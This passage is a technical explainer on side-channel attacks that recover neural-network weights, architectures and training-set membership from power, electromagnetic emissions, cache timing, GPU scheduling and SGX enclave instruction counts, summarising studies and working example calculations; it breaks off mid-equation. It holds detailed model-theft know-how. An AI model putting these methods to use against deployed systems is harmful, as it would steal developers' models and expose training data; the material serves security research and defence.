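# Bounding side-channel leakage of model weights and training data during inference

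## Weights, training data and side channels

A neural network is stored mostly as a long list of numbers called weights, which it learns in training and which determine its outputs. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. Even if a company never hands out the file of weights, inference may reveal information about them, because each multiplication takes time, draws power and gives off radiation, and all of these can depend on the numbers involved.

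Suppose a server multiplies a secret weight, a whole number from 0 to 7, by an input of 3. If the weight is 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four ones. No other weight in that range gives a product with four ones. In a common model of chip emissions, radiation increases with the number of ones in a value as it crosses the chip's internal wiring. An observer who knew the input and could read the number of ones from the radiation could therefore identify this weight after a single multiplication. In practice, measurements are far noisier, weights have many more possible values, and a chip does many multiplications at once. Even so, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered weights from small Nvidia boards by repeating the measurement over many known inputs and keeping the guess that best explained the recordings.

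The other thing to measure is time, which varies on modern hardware for many reasons. Large models run mainly on accelerators, which are chips, or parts of chips, designed for matrix arithmetic. The most common is the graphics processor (GPU), and Intel builds a matrix-multiplication unit called AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions) into some of its server processors. Processors also keep recently used data in caches, small fast memories close to the arithmetic units, so a second read of an address usually finishes sooner than the first. They also use speculation, which means they execute instructions before it is clear whether they are needed and discard the results if they were not. The discarded work can still leave data in a cache. Caches, predictors, buffers and power controls together hold the processor's microarchitectural state, which programs cannot read directly but which affects how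 long their instructions take.

### Answers, covert channels and side channels

The most obvious way for information about a model to leave a server is through the model's answers. A customer who sends enough queries can train a copy on the replies, and in some cases can solve for the parameters. But the provider controls that interface and can limit the rate of queries or make the outputs less precise, as Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kraken*. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) separates such querying from attacks on the physical implementation. This distinction matters for any claim of protection, because preventing all leakage from the hardware would not make the answers less informative.

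A covert channel sends data through a resource that wasn't designed for communication, and it needs a malicious sender that already has access to the data. For example, a malicious program on the server might be able to read the weights but have no permission to send anything out. It can signal a one by filling a shared cache with its own data, and a zero by leaving the cache alone. A partner program on the same machine times its own reads to recover the bits.

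A side channel uses the same hardware as a covert channel, but no insider leaks the data on purpose. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating-system defences, describes the sender as an unwitting victim who leaks information in the course of normal work. The defences discussed below have to limit this leakage, but researchers often measure covert channels instead. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) explains why. Two colluding programs can use a mechanism far more efficiently than a spy can exploit a victim, so the capacity of the covert channel (the most information, in bits per observation, that any use of it can convey) also caps the side channel. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) objects that capacity assumes complete and reliable decoding, which a thief content with a good guess does not need, so the choice of measure matters to any formal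 bound.

### Three observers

Someone with physical access can open the case and hold a probe over the chip. For *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues sampled the radiation from a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, 20 billion times a second while its GPU ran at 920 MHz, or about 22 samples per clock cycle. A trace is one recording of power or radiation during one run. A physical observer can also tap the connection to memory and log the addresses the processor reads. Buyers of cameras, drones and cars have this kind of access to their own devices, but in a data centre it requires an insider or a break-in. In an exploratory test, the same team still found leakage 100 cm from a GPU and through glass.

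A co-resident attacker runs ordinary software on the same processor or accelerator as the model. In a shared cloud, this may only require renting capacity on the same machine. The attacker times their own instructions instead of using a physical probe. The timing precision needed depends on what hardware the two programs share. According to *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (2020), an attacker must distinguish 5 cycles from 15 in the small cache nearest the core, but 500 from 800 in the large last-level cache. Some channels require sharing a core, while others require only sharing a chip or motherboard.

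AMX offers a much larger signal. Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues found in *GATEBLEED* that one AMX instruction takes from about 50 to 20,000 cycles, depending on how long the unit has been idle. By timing that instruction, a program can therefore detect whether the previous user of the core had just used AMX.

The distinction between these two observers is not sharp. Many processors let software read their power draw, and earlier attacks used those readings instead of a probe. Some neighbours also have more than ordinary rights. *Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) considers a hostile cloud operating system and a model running inside an enclave, a region of memory that the hardware stops the operating system from accessing. The operating system still allocates the enclave's memory, so it can grant a single page at a time. Every move to another page then triggers a fault, and the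 sequence of faults reveals the model's path through its code.

A remote client has none of this and can measure only response times. It gets one measurement per reply, or one per piece of text if the service streams its output, and each includes network delays. The three positions matter because a given defence works against attackers in only some of them. For example, a system call cannot stop radio waves. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) separates physical channels such as heat, power, radiation and sound from those that an unprivileged program can use, and treats only the latter as a primary concern of the operating system.

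### Three secrets

A model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. It tends to leak first. According to *CloakLM* (2026), timing on shared links and storage reveals only coarse properties like these, and *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes earlier work that inferred layer types from power and radiation. The architecture is often not secret anyway. *BarraCUDA* assumes an attacker who already knows it, and *Privado* treats it as public.

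Cryptographic keys are short, as *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) notes, while a network may have billions of parameters. A channel that leaks one useful bit per second would reveal a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes, but would take about 35,000 years to reveal 70 billion 16-bit weights. That is a generous margin against theft of a complete copy, but a thief may not need one. Many companies start from a public model and adjust a small subset of its weights, and then, as *Kraken* points out, only that subset is worth stealing.

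Facts about the training data contain even fewer bits. Membership inference means determining whether a given record, such as a patient's scan or a copyrighted manuscript, was in the training set. The answer is one bit per record, which would leak in a second at the rate assumed above. A leakage limit that protects the weights very well can therefore fail to hide whether a record was in the training set.

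Weights are also stored as bytes at definite addresses, so a defender can encrypt them or keep other programs away from them. Whether a record was in the training set is not stored at any address and shows only in the model's behaviour. Models tend to be more confident on records they trained on, and if the amount of computation depends on confidence, that difference can affect hardware activity. Kalyanapu and colleagues build their account of the problem on this distinction, and *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) examines membership leakage through power measurements on small devices. An attacker who obtains all the weights can run the model privately and test for membership as often as they like, but learning whether a record was in the training set reveals almost nothing about any weight.

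Much timing research concerns users' prompts, which are a separate secret from the weights and training data. For example, *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) distinguished between two encrypted queries almost every time.

### Why dense inference looks constant-time

Cryptographers have long used constant-time execution, in which the sequence of instructions and memory addresses does not depend on secrets, to protect against timing attacks. Dense matrix multiplication seems to have this property without modification because it uses every weight. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 16,777,216 multiplications whatever the weights are, and the processor can fetch the operands in the same order every time. Only the dimensions of the matrices affect the sequence, so an observer of addresses might learn the architecture but not the values of the weights.

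Grover and colleagues made the argument for image and sequence networks, where such multiplication accounts for over 90% of the computation, and *Visor* (2020), a system for private video analysis, relies on the same regularity. Both also found exceptions, such as ReLU, a common step between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero. Typical code for ReLU branches on the sign of each number. Grover and colleagues used only the memory accesses of these steps to identify handwritten digits in encrypted images with 97% accuracy, compared with 99% for the network itself. The leak is simple to fix, because each branch either writes a value or does nothing, and processors have an instruction that does the same without branching.

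Newer models and accelerators break the pattern in ways that are harder to fix. Some hardware skips multiplications by zero, so the number of zeros affects the running time. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used this effect to predict a network's classifications. Other networks have early exits, which let them stop after a few layers if their confidence is already high. A mixture of experts sends each input through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts that uses four (3.125%) for each piece of text. The choice of experts depends on the input and on learned weights, so the addresses now depend on them too.

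A careful programmer can find all of that in the code, but power management can change how long identical instructions take. The idle states of AMX are one example. On GPUs, *FinGraV* (2024) reports that heavy matrix multiplications drew so much power that the firmware lowered the clock frequency. Power also depends on the data. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same multiplication at the same size on an Nvidia A100 GPU and saw power vary by up to 67% with the matrix values alone. Together, these two findings mean that weights can affect power, which can affect clock frequency and therefore running time.

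Tao and colleagues may have observed the last step of this path, a change in running time, while comparing two pieces of training software. On one Nvidia B300 GPU, a dense multiplication took 24.7 milliseconds with normally distributed random weights and 19.4 with all weights set to zero, a drop of 21%. They made a single run of five timed calls per case and did not record power or clock frequency, so the cause is unknown. All-zero weights are also unlike a trained model's, and two different random distributions gave times within 5% of each other. They also cite A100 experiments in which the values changed the power but not the running time, at a matrix size chosen to avoid throttling. The measurement is good evidence that a fixed sequence of instructions does not guarantee a fixed running time, but not that anyone can recover a trained model's weights from timing.

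### Fixed rules and unlisted channels

Defenders usually respond to a side channel by finding it and closing it, but this does not address unlisted channels, which they have not identified. There is good reason to expect more of these, because manufacturers typically do not fully document the inner workings of their processors. *Osiris* (2021), a tool that searches for such channels automatically, starts from this premise. AMX's five power states, for example, were undocumented when Kalyanapu and colleagues uncovered them in a product already on sale.

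Another response is to train a detector that recognises attacks by their behaviour. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested three such detectors, which had detection rates of 63% to 100% on five earlier attacks but only 6% to 10% on the team's own attack. The detectors were trained on attacks that loop and compete for resources, whereas this one mostly waits for a circuit to cool. This is only one attack, chosen by the people who built it, but it shows the general difficulty of catching unknown channels with a detector trained on known ones.

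A non-learned defence follows a fixed rule in hardware or software. A blanket defence is a non-learned defence that applies a measure everywhere, without first locating the leaks. Keeping AMX powered at all times is a non-learned defence but not a blanket one, because somebody had to discover the AMX channel before anyone could think of it. Making every processor clear its caches and predictors whenever it switches from one user to another is a blanket defence, because the defender can adopt it without knowing which of those parts leaks.

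The central question is whether such a rule can bound leakage through channels that nobody has identified. The most favourable case is a remote client. If a server holds every reply until a fixed moment, and the computation always finishes before then, the client cannot detect a slowdown from any cache or power state, because the slowdown could only have affected the client's timing through the response time. A co-resident attacker does not have to rely on response time. Kalyanapu and colleagues assumed a model padded to constant total running time, and they could still tell when it had exited early by timing AMX themselves.

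## Recovering weights from power use and electromagnetic emissions

Correlation analysis is the standard way to recover secret numbers from recordings of power use or electromagnetic emissions. It grew out of work on extracting cryptographic keys from smartcards. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues used it to choose among guesses at the weights by comparing the recordings with the emissions expected under each guess.

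### Guessing one weight at a time

A processor can't compute a long weighted sum in a single step. It keeps a running total in a register, a small storage slot next to the arithmetic units, and adds one product or a few products at a time. After step *j* the total is

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j

where w_j is a weight and x_j is an input. The new total overwrites the old one, and each bit that flips between 0 and 1 uses a little energy. An attacker who knows the inputs and the earlier weights also knows the old total, so only w_j is missing. Each guess for w_j then predicts a number of flipped bits for each input.

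Suppose the register holds 3 (0011 in binary), the secret weight is 1, 2 or 3, and the attacker runs the device with inputs of 1, 2 and 3. If the weight is 3, the new totals are 6 (0110), 9 (1001) and 12 (1100), so two, two and four bits flip. The probe reads 20, 24 and 40 in arbitrary units.

| Guess | New totals | Predicted flips | Correlation with the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 2, 2 | −0.65 |
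| 2 | 5, 7, 9 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6, 9, 12 | 2, 2, 4 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 1 means the readings rise and fall in exact proportion to the prediction, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The attacker picks 3, works out the new totals, and moves on to the next weight.

Correlation ignores scale, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many units one flip adds, but guesses whose predictions differ only in scale will tie. If 4 had also been a possible weight, its predicted flips would have been 1, 1 and 2, half the numbers for 3, and both guesses would have scored 0.98. A fourth input of 5 would break the tie, because the predicted count would be two flips for both weights.

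Counting flips is one of two common models of emissions. The other counts the ones in a value's binary form, as in the earlier example of a weight of 5. Horvath and colleagues recovered weights with both models in *BarraCUDA*.

### Why weak signals need many traces

In a real trace, the flips of interest are mixed with everything else the chip is doing, and with only three readings a wrong guess can easily fit by luck. More traces reduce the luck. If a wrong guess has nothing to do with the right one, its correlation over *n* traces scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The correlation for the right guess settles at some value ρ. With tens of thousands of guesses, the luckiest wrong one will typically reach about four standard deviations, so the right one should stand out at around five. That gives a rule of thumb:

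n ≈ 25 / ρ²

A correlation of 0.1 needs about 2,500 traces, 0.01 needs 250,000, and 0.001 needs 25 million. Halving the correlation quadruples the work.

Parallel hardware lowers ρ, the correlation between the attacker's prediction and the measured signal. If 1,000 similar and independent calculations run at once and the attacker predicts only one of them, the prediction explains a thousandth of the variation in the signal. The correlation is the square root of that share, about 0.03, so the attacker needs about 25,000 traces even with a perfect probe.

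*Guess My Weight* describes an attack on a microcontroller that does one thing at a time and runs at 7.37 MHz, about 125 times slower than the Jetson GPU in *Kraken*. The software multiplied floating-point numbers with a routine of many simple instructions, so each product affected the chip's power use at several moments. At the five moments the team chose, the correlation between power use and the number of ones in the product's binary form ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 in absolute value.

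The team used these correlations only to choose the moments. To identify the weight, they first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights and learned the typical power use for each number of ones in the weight's binary form. They then took traces from a network with a fixed, unknown weight and scored each guess by how probable it made those traces. This recovered all 32 bits of the weight in 99% of trials with 171 traces and in every trial with 263 or more.

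The rule of thumb suggests a few dozen traces for correlations this high. In one run, the right weight ranked above its 1,024 nearest neighbours after seven traces, but some more distant candidates took hundreds to rule out. These were the right weight divided by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Halving a floating-point number usually changes only its exponent, so the predicted power for these candidates is similar, as it was for 3 and 4 in the toy example. The number of traces needed therefore depends on how similar the candidates' predicted power is, as well as on the noise.

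This setting is very favourable to the attacker. The target was the first weight in a network with 19 neurons, and the team learned the power patterns on the same physical board they later attacked. A real attacker would usually have to learn them on a different copy of the device.

### Detecting leakage without recovering a weight

An evaluator often wants to know whether a device leaks at all before attempting an attack. The usual tool is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). For weights, the evaluator records one set of traces with a chosen weight held fixed and another in which that weight takes random values, keeping everything else the same. At each moment in the trace, a t-test compares the two sets:

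t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here m is the average signal in a set, v is its variance and n is the number of traces. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a sign of leakage.

A positive leakage test means that the signal depends on the weight in some way. It doesn't identify the weight, and the evaluator has to control the weight to run the test. Detecting leakage usually takes far fewer traces than an attack. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues detected the influence of one weight with about 30,000 traces on a board where recovering weights took up to 20 million.

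Chance alone produces a value beyond 4.5 about seven times in a million. A trace of one layer on that board had 400,000 samples, so it would be expected to produce two or three false alarms. The team therefore checked some of the detections by predicting the flips from the known weights and looking for a correlation.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The test compares averages, so it can miss a weight that changes only the spread of the signal. It also covers only the probe position and number of traces the evaluator tried.

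### Small Nvidia boards

*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the earlier attacks on weights. Almost all targeted microcontrollers or FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits), and they typically recovered one to eight bits per weight. Attacks on GPUs had mostly recovered only the model's architecture. The exception was the attack in an early version of *BarraCUDA*. The figures below come from that paper's October 2024 version; the USENIX Security conference published the final version in August 2025.

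Horvath and colleagues attacked the Jetson Orin Nano and an older board, the Jetson Nano. Both ran a version of EfficientNet-B0, a standard image-recognition network, with random rather than trained weights. The team removed the heatsinks and held a probe near capacitors that supply the chip with power. They used an identical board, on which they could set the weights themselves, to find out when each weight leaked.

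| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Search time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Alignment is necessary because the GPU doesn't do the same work at exactly the same moment in every run. On one computer, 9,564 searches of six minutes each would take about 40 days, four times as long as the recording, but the searches are independent enough to divide among many computers.

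The Orin Nano has eight times as many general-purpose cores, yet recovering its weights took fewer traces, 300,000 on average. By the rule of thumb, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.009, and 20 million traces correspond to about 0.001. The boards differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. Increasing the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) from 1 to 16 on the Orin Nano raised the number of traces needed only to 500,000. The batch used 14 times as many threads, but the small GPU couldn't run them all at once, so most of the extra work made each run longer instead of noisier.

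A bigger obstacle was that one instruction on the Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds all four products to the total. Only the combined result reaches the register, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations instead of 256. In the first layer, the attacker supplies the inputs and can easily set three of the four to zero, which removes three of the weights from the sum. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which are harder to control. The team therefore recovered only one layer on this board. They concluded that extracting the full model was beyond their own computing resources, but not those of a well-funded company or state.

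### Tensor Cores

Large models run mainly on Tensor Cores, units inside Nvidia GPUs that multiply small matrices in one instruction, and rarely on the general-purpose cores that *BarraCUDA* targeted. Tensor Cores do more calculations at once, so each calculation contributes a smaller share of the signal.

Horvath and colleagues, in *Kraken*, turned some of that parallelism to the attacker's advantage. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps. In the implementation they studied, a warp multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same time. An attacker who models one of these products has to treat the other 15 as noise, but all 16 depend on the same unknown weight. The team therefore predicted the flips for all 16 and added them up:

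P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

where each HD (for Hamming distance) is the number of bits that flip in one result. If the products contributed equally and independently, the prediction would explain 16 times as much of the variation, and by the rule of thumb the attacker would need 16 times fewer traces.

The network also reuses each weight later in the same run, as it moves a small filter across an image. The team combined two or three of these uses by adding the predictions, and by adding the corresponding measurements and squaring the sum. They called this a higher-order attack.

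The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network on a Jetson Orin Nano. The layer had 32 filters with nine 8-bit weights each. The paper gives two different averages for the number of traces, 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. In the best combined case it plots, which uses three moments for a single weight, the correct value ranked first just after 10,000 traces.

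*Kraken* contrasts its results with the "millions of traces" that *BarraCUDA* required. However, *BarraCUDA* needed an average of 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, and at most 3 million. Depending on which of *Kraken*'s two averages is right, its attack used either a third as many traces or no fewer. Even an equal number would be an advance, because *Kraken* attacked more parallel hardware running at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. But the team kept the most helpful condition of the earlier work, setting three of every four inputs to zero, and expected to need more traces without it.

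### A language model from a metre away

The same team then tried a full-sized graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion weights. They used a radio antenna instead of a probe against the chip, and tuned it to 2,565 MHz, a clock frequency of the GPU. The strength of the clock signal varies slightly with the data the GPU is processing, much as an AM radio signal varies with the sound it carries. The recordings clearly showed how many pieces of text the model generated, because each needs a separate pass through the network.

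The team first ran the leakage test on weights, varying one weight in the first layer, keeping the others fixed and recording 300,000 traces. The test detected the change, including in a run with the antenna 25 cm from the chip and 128 copies of the same input in the batch. This showed that a single weight among a billion measurably affected the radiation, but it recovered no weights.

*Kraken* tried to recover only one weight from each of three matrices in the model's first layer, the query, key and value matrices. The team assumed that they already knew the first seven weights in each matrix and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. With the antenna 100 cm away and glass in between, they recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, or 2 million in total, and averaged each group of 500. The attack recovered the query weight exactly, but the correct value ranked fifth for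 the key matrix and twelfth for the value matrix. At 25 cm without glass, 1 million traces gave better results.

The paper describes the far-field attack as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical. The attack still weakens the assumption that an attacker must open the case to pick up weight-dependent signals. Metal shielding would address the signal at this range.

### Architectures through walls

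Radiation can still reveal a model's architecture at a greater distance. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at the NDSS computer security conference, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) identified the layers of neural networks from up to six metres away, with equipment small enough to hide in a backpack. Their attack, ModelSpy, relies on different types of layer producing different memory traffic, which changes the strength of the GPU's radio emissions.

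The team trained a neural network to read these patterns. Recording labelled radio signals is slow, so they first trained it on logs of memory traffic from 2,300 networks running on their own GPUs, then on radio recordings from 260 more. They tested it on another 260 unseen networks running on five consumer graphics cards, with the antenna one metre away by default. The system identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6% of moments in the recordings, and correctly estimated 94.0% of settings, such as filter sizes.

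In the distance tests, which used one card, accuracy for layer types was still above 86% at five metres but had dropped to 42% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference, but average accuracy for layer types fell to 70.5% when the team trained on one generation of GPU and tested on another. The team showed signals from Llama and ChatGPT-type models only as a sign that the method might extend to them, and left models spread over several GPUs to future work.

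ModelSpy needed recordings of only 0.12 seconds on average to recover an architecture, whereas *Kraken* needed 2 million traces to try to recover three weights. A layer changes the memory traffic for many clock cycles, but the value of one weight affects only a few bits for a few cycles. Recovering an architecture from six metres away therefore doesn't show that weights leak usefully at that range. Knowing the architecture still helps an attacker, because *BarraCUDA* assumes that knowledge and because it makes it easier to build a similar model on which to prepare attacks. Xiao and colleagues tested the second use by working out small changes to images on a substitute model and trying the changed images on the real one. On average, 54% fooled the real model when the substitute used the recovered architecture, compared with 31% when the team used a mixture of common architectures.

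### How the effort grows

An attacker can recover more weights without collecting proportionally more traces. A trace of a layer contains the effects of all its weights at different moments, so the attacker can search the same traces for each weight. *BarraCUDA* used one set of traces with random inputs for all the weights on the Jetson Nano. In another test, on the Orin Nano, a layer had 512 neurons with 784 weights each, and the attack didn't need separate traces for each neuron because they all received the same inputs. This reuse has limits, because a larger model takes longer to run and may use parts of the chip that one probe can't pick up. Larger models also need more storage for traces. On the Jetson Nano, 20 million traces of the first layer alone, with 400,000 samples each, would fill 8 terabytes at one byte per sample.

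An attacker has to repeat the search for every weight, and the amount of computation depends mostly on how many unknown weights contribute to one result. When running Llama, the RTX 4090 adds eight products before it writes to the register, so guessing all eight 16-bit weights together would mean trying 2¹²⁸ combinations, which is infeasible.

*Kraken* proposes a shortcut in which the attacker varies one input and holds the other seven constant. Those seven products then add up to a single unknown constant, which has at most 2³² possible values. The remaining weight has 5,106 possible values by the paper's count, or about 12 bits. (The paper's stated range of weight sizes, 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, would actually contain about 8,500 values in this number format, but that adds less than one bit.) The total is 44 bits, or about 18 trillion guesses per weight. The attacker has to repeat this for each weight,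 so the number of guesses grows in proportion to the number of weights, rather than exponentially as it would if the attacker had to guess them all together.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a public model to a new task. In the common LoRA method, two thin matrices adjust one large matrix. For example, adjusting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix might take one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, or 65,536 weights in total. Adjusting 16 such matrices would take 1,048,576 weights. The Llama experiment attacked the model's ordinary matrices, not an adapter.

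The speed reported in *BarraCUDA* gives a rough estimate of how long the search would take. Its software tested about 35,000 guesses in six minutes. If each guess involved 20 million traces, the software made about 2 billion comparisons per second, each between one guess and one trace. The table assumes the same speed but only 4,000 averaged traces, as in the far-field experiment. It shows the time on one computer for the 44-bit search and for the easiest case, in which the attacker already knows the other seven weights each time.

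| | Adapter, about 1 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at 44 bits per weight | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10²² |
| Time on one computer | about 1.2 million years | about 1.1 billion years |
| Guesses with seven neighbours known | 5.4 × 10⁹ | 5.1 × 10¹² |
| Time on one computer | about 3 hours | about 4 months |

Better software and thousands of GPUs would reduce these times, and an attacker might reuse the constant found for one weight when searching for its neighbours. *Kraken* argues that a 44-bit search is manageable for an adapter if the attacker has enough computing power. On the assumptions above, that search would take more than a thousand years even with a thousand such computers. The gap of 2³² between the two cases matters more than the difference between an adapter and a whole model. If a leak exposed each product separately, the search would take little compute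 even for a billion weights.

The shortcut also requires the attacker to vary one input value while holding seven others constant, which is hard to do with a language model. The model turns each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers, so a user who chooses the text still can't change one number in the list independently of the others. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to force the values with a technique such as laser fault injection, which disturbs the circuit with light, or target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. They left the second option to future work because they didn't know exactly how Tensor Cores calculate their partial sums.

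Deep networks are also harder to attack because errors carry over from one layer to the next. To predict the flips in the second layer, the attacker needs that layer's inputs and calculates them using the weights recovered for the first. A wrong weight in the first layer makes these inputs wrong, which weakens the correlation for the right guesses in the second and makes further errors more likely. In simulations, Horváth and colleagues found that this error propagation made existing methods inefficient for recovering the parameters of deep networks.

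## Weight information from shared processors and encrypted memory

Attackers who share hardware with a model but have no physical probe usually recover only its architecture. A few attacks recover some information about the weights, and the one that came closest to recovering exact values needed full control of the operating system.

### Matrix sizes from a shared cache

Large matrices don't fit in a cache, so software libraries cut them into blocks and multiply one block at a time. The block size is public or easy to work out, so anyone who can count the blocks can calculate the size of the matrices. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) counted the blocks using a program running on the same processor chip as the model.

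In Prime+Probe, one of their methods, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the data again. A slow read means the victim used that part of the cache and pushed the attacker's data out. The attacker can follow the multiplication code's progress through the blocks by watching the part of the cache that the code uses.

The attacker can then work out the architecture from the matrix sizes. In a network where every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, each layer needs one matrix multiplication, so the number of multiplications equals the number of layers. The number of rows in a weight matrix is the number of neurons feeding into it. Image networks take slightly more work because the library usually turns each patch of the image under a filter into a column of D × R² numbers, where D is the number of incoming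 channels and R is the width of the filter. If the attacker finds 576 rows and the previous layer produced 64 channels, R² is 576 / 64 = 9, so the filters are three pixels wide.

In the final version of the paper, from 2020, Yan and colleagues cut the number of possible architectures for the layers of VGG-16, an image network, from more than 5.4 trillion to 16, and for the modules of ResNet-50, a more complicated network, from more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. They recovered no weights, as expected with dense multiplication.

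This attack depends on knowing the victim's library. A compiler can turn a model into a standalone program that calls no library, but that program also leaks information about the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Devil is in the (Micro-) Architectures* that compilers speed up each layer by arranging its loops to suit the layer's dimensions and the cache, so different layers produce different patterns of cache use. The researchers built a database of 372 operations from 28 image networks and used it to identify the types and sizes of layers in compiled versions of ResNet18 and VGG16.

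### Taking turns on a GPU

When two programs share an Nvidia GPU, it uses time-slicing by default, running one for a short period and then switching to the other. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that a slice lasts at most about 2 milliseconds but can be shorter if the program has less work to do. The slice lengths of the program under attack therefore depend on the model it is running.

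To measure the victim's time slices, the team launched an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds when running alone. This is too long for one slice, so the GPU runs about 2.1 milliseconds of the loop, gives the victim a slice, and then runs the remaining 0.4. The total is 2.5 milliseconds plus the victim's slice and about 0.2 of overhead, so if the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds, the victim's slice lasted about 0.5. Repeating the loop gives a sequence of slice lengths, and the attacker needs only timing functions that any GPU user can call.

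The victim in this experiment was training an image network, not running inference. The team had already recorded 20 candidate architectures and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's F1 score averaged 94.4% across three consumer GPUs. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of each architecture's cases that it finds.) Results were almost the same when the victim trained on images the attacker hadn't used in preparation.

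Other programs running on the GPU made the attack less reliable. On one GPU, the score averaged 86% when the amount of background work matched that during preparation, and 68% when it differed. The lowest score was 50%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 architectures.

Kim and colleagues point out that training is a convenient target because it repeats the same work many times. A busy inference server does too, but the team didn't test one. The attack picks from 20 known architectures, which is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, and it doesn't reveal the values of the weights. It is relevant here mainly as a recent example of an unlisted channel. Earlier GPU defences concentrated on caches and performance counters, so they have little effect on an attack that uses neither. Dividing the GPU into isolated partitions would remove the shared schedule.

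### Multiplication by zero

Some hardware reveals more than the size of a matrix. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that the running time of AMX, Intel's matrix unit, depends on how many zeros it multiplies. A program with 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when the matrices contained no zeros, 45,953 when half the numbers were zeros, and 38,747 when all of them were, which is 28% fewer than with no zeros. Tao and colleagues saw a similar drop on a GPU, but *THOR* used the effect in an attack.

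The target was a single-layer network with 64 hidden weights. The attacker ran an ordinary program on the same server, sent inputs to the model and timed its replies. A product is zero if either factor is, so setting an input to zero saves time only if the corresponding weight isn't already zero.

The attacker generated a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros for the 64 inputs, then made a second pattern by swapping the zeros and non-zeros. If one pattern was clearly slower, the attacker kept it, because it probably lined up more non-zero inputs with non-zero weights. Over many rounds, inputs with non-zero weights were non-zero in most of the kept patterns, while inputs with zero weights were non-zero in about half, because they had no effect on which pattern was slower. The success rate was 60% after five minutes and 100% after 50 minutes.

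The attack reveals which weights are zero (the model's sparsity pattern), but not the values of the others. It would be most informative for a pruned model, in which the developer has set many weights to zero to save computation. It is also slow. Sixty-four yes-or-no answers in 50 minutes is 76.8 bits per hour, and at that rate, finding the zeros among a million weights would take about a year and a half. A larger network would probably take longer, since each weight would have a smaller effect on the total time and the attacker couldn't directly set the inputs to deeper layers.

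The cause is uncertain. The effect persisted when the team fixed the processor's clock frequency, and they suggested that AMX has some mechanism for skipping zeros. However, they could measure a significant difference only when AMX had recently been idle, which simple skipping wouldn't explain. They proposed keeping the unit in its fastest state, which increased power use by 2.59% to 12.33% in their tests.

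### Counting instructions inside an enclave

An attacker who controls the operating system can learn much more. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) enclaves don't stop the operating system from interrupting the program inside. The SGX-Step tool can interrupt an enclave after every instruction and check which 4-kilobyte pages of memory the enclave has just used. This gives an exact count of the instructions the program executes on each page, without the noise in power or cache measurements.

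*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) uses instruction counts to recover weights. The attack relies on the activation function, which a network applies to each weighted sum (ReLU is one example), rather than on the matrix multiplication. The first network attacked used the exponential function, which Intel's SGX library calculates with different code for different ranges of input. If the input is above 88.72168, the result is too large to store and the function returns after 17 instructions. An attacker who sees 17 instructions therefore knows that the input was above that threshold.

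Suppose the function receives the product of a secret weight w and an input x that the attacker chooses. The attacker tries a large x, then a smaller one, and keeps halving the interval until they find the value at which the instruction count changes. If this happens at x = 3.2164, then

w = 88.72168 / 3.2164 ≈ 27.584

A real neuron adds several products and a constant called the bias, b. For a neuron with two inputs, each search produces an equation of the form

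w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = threshold

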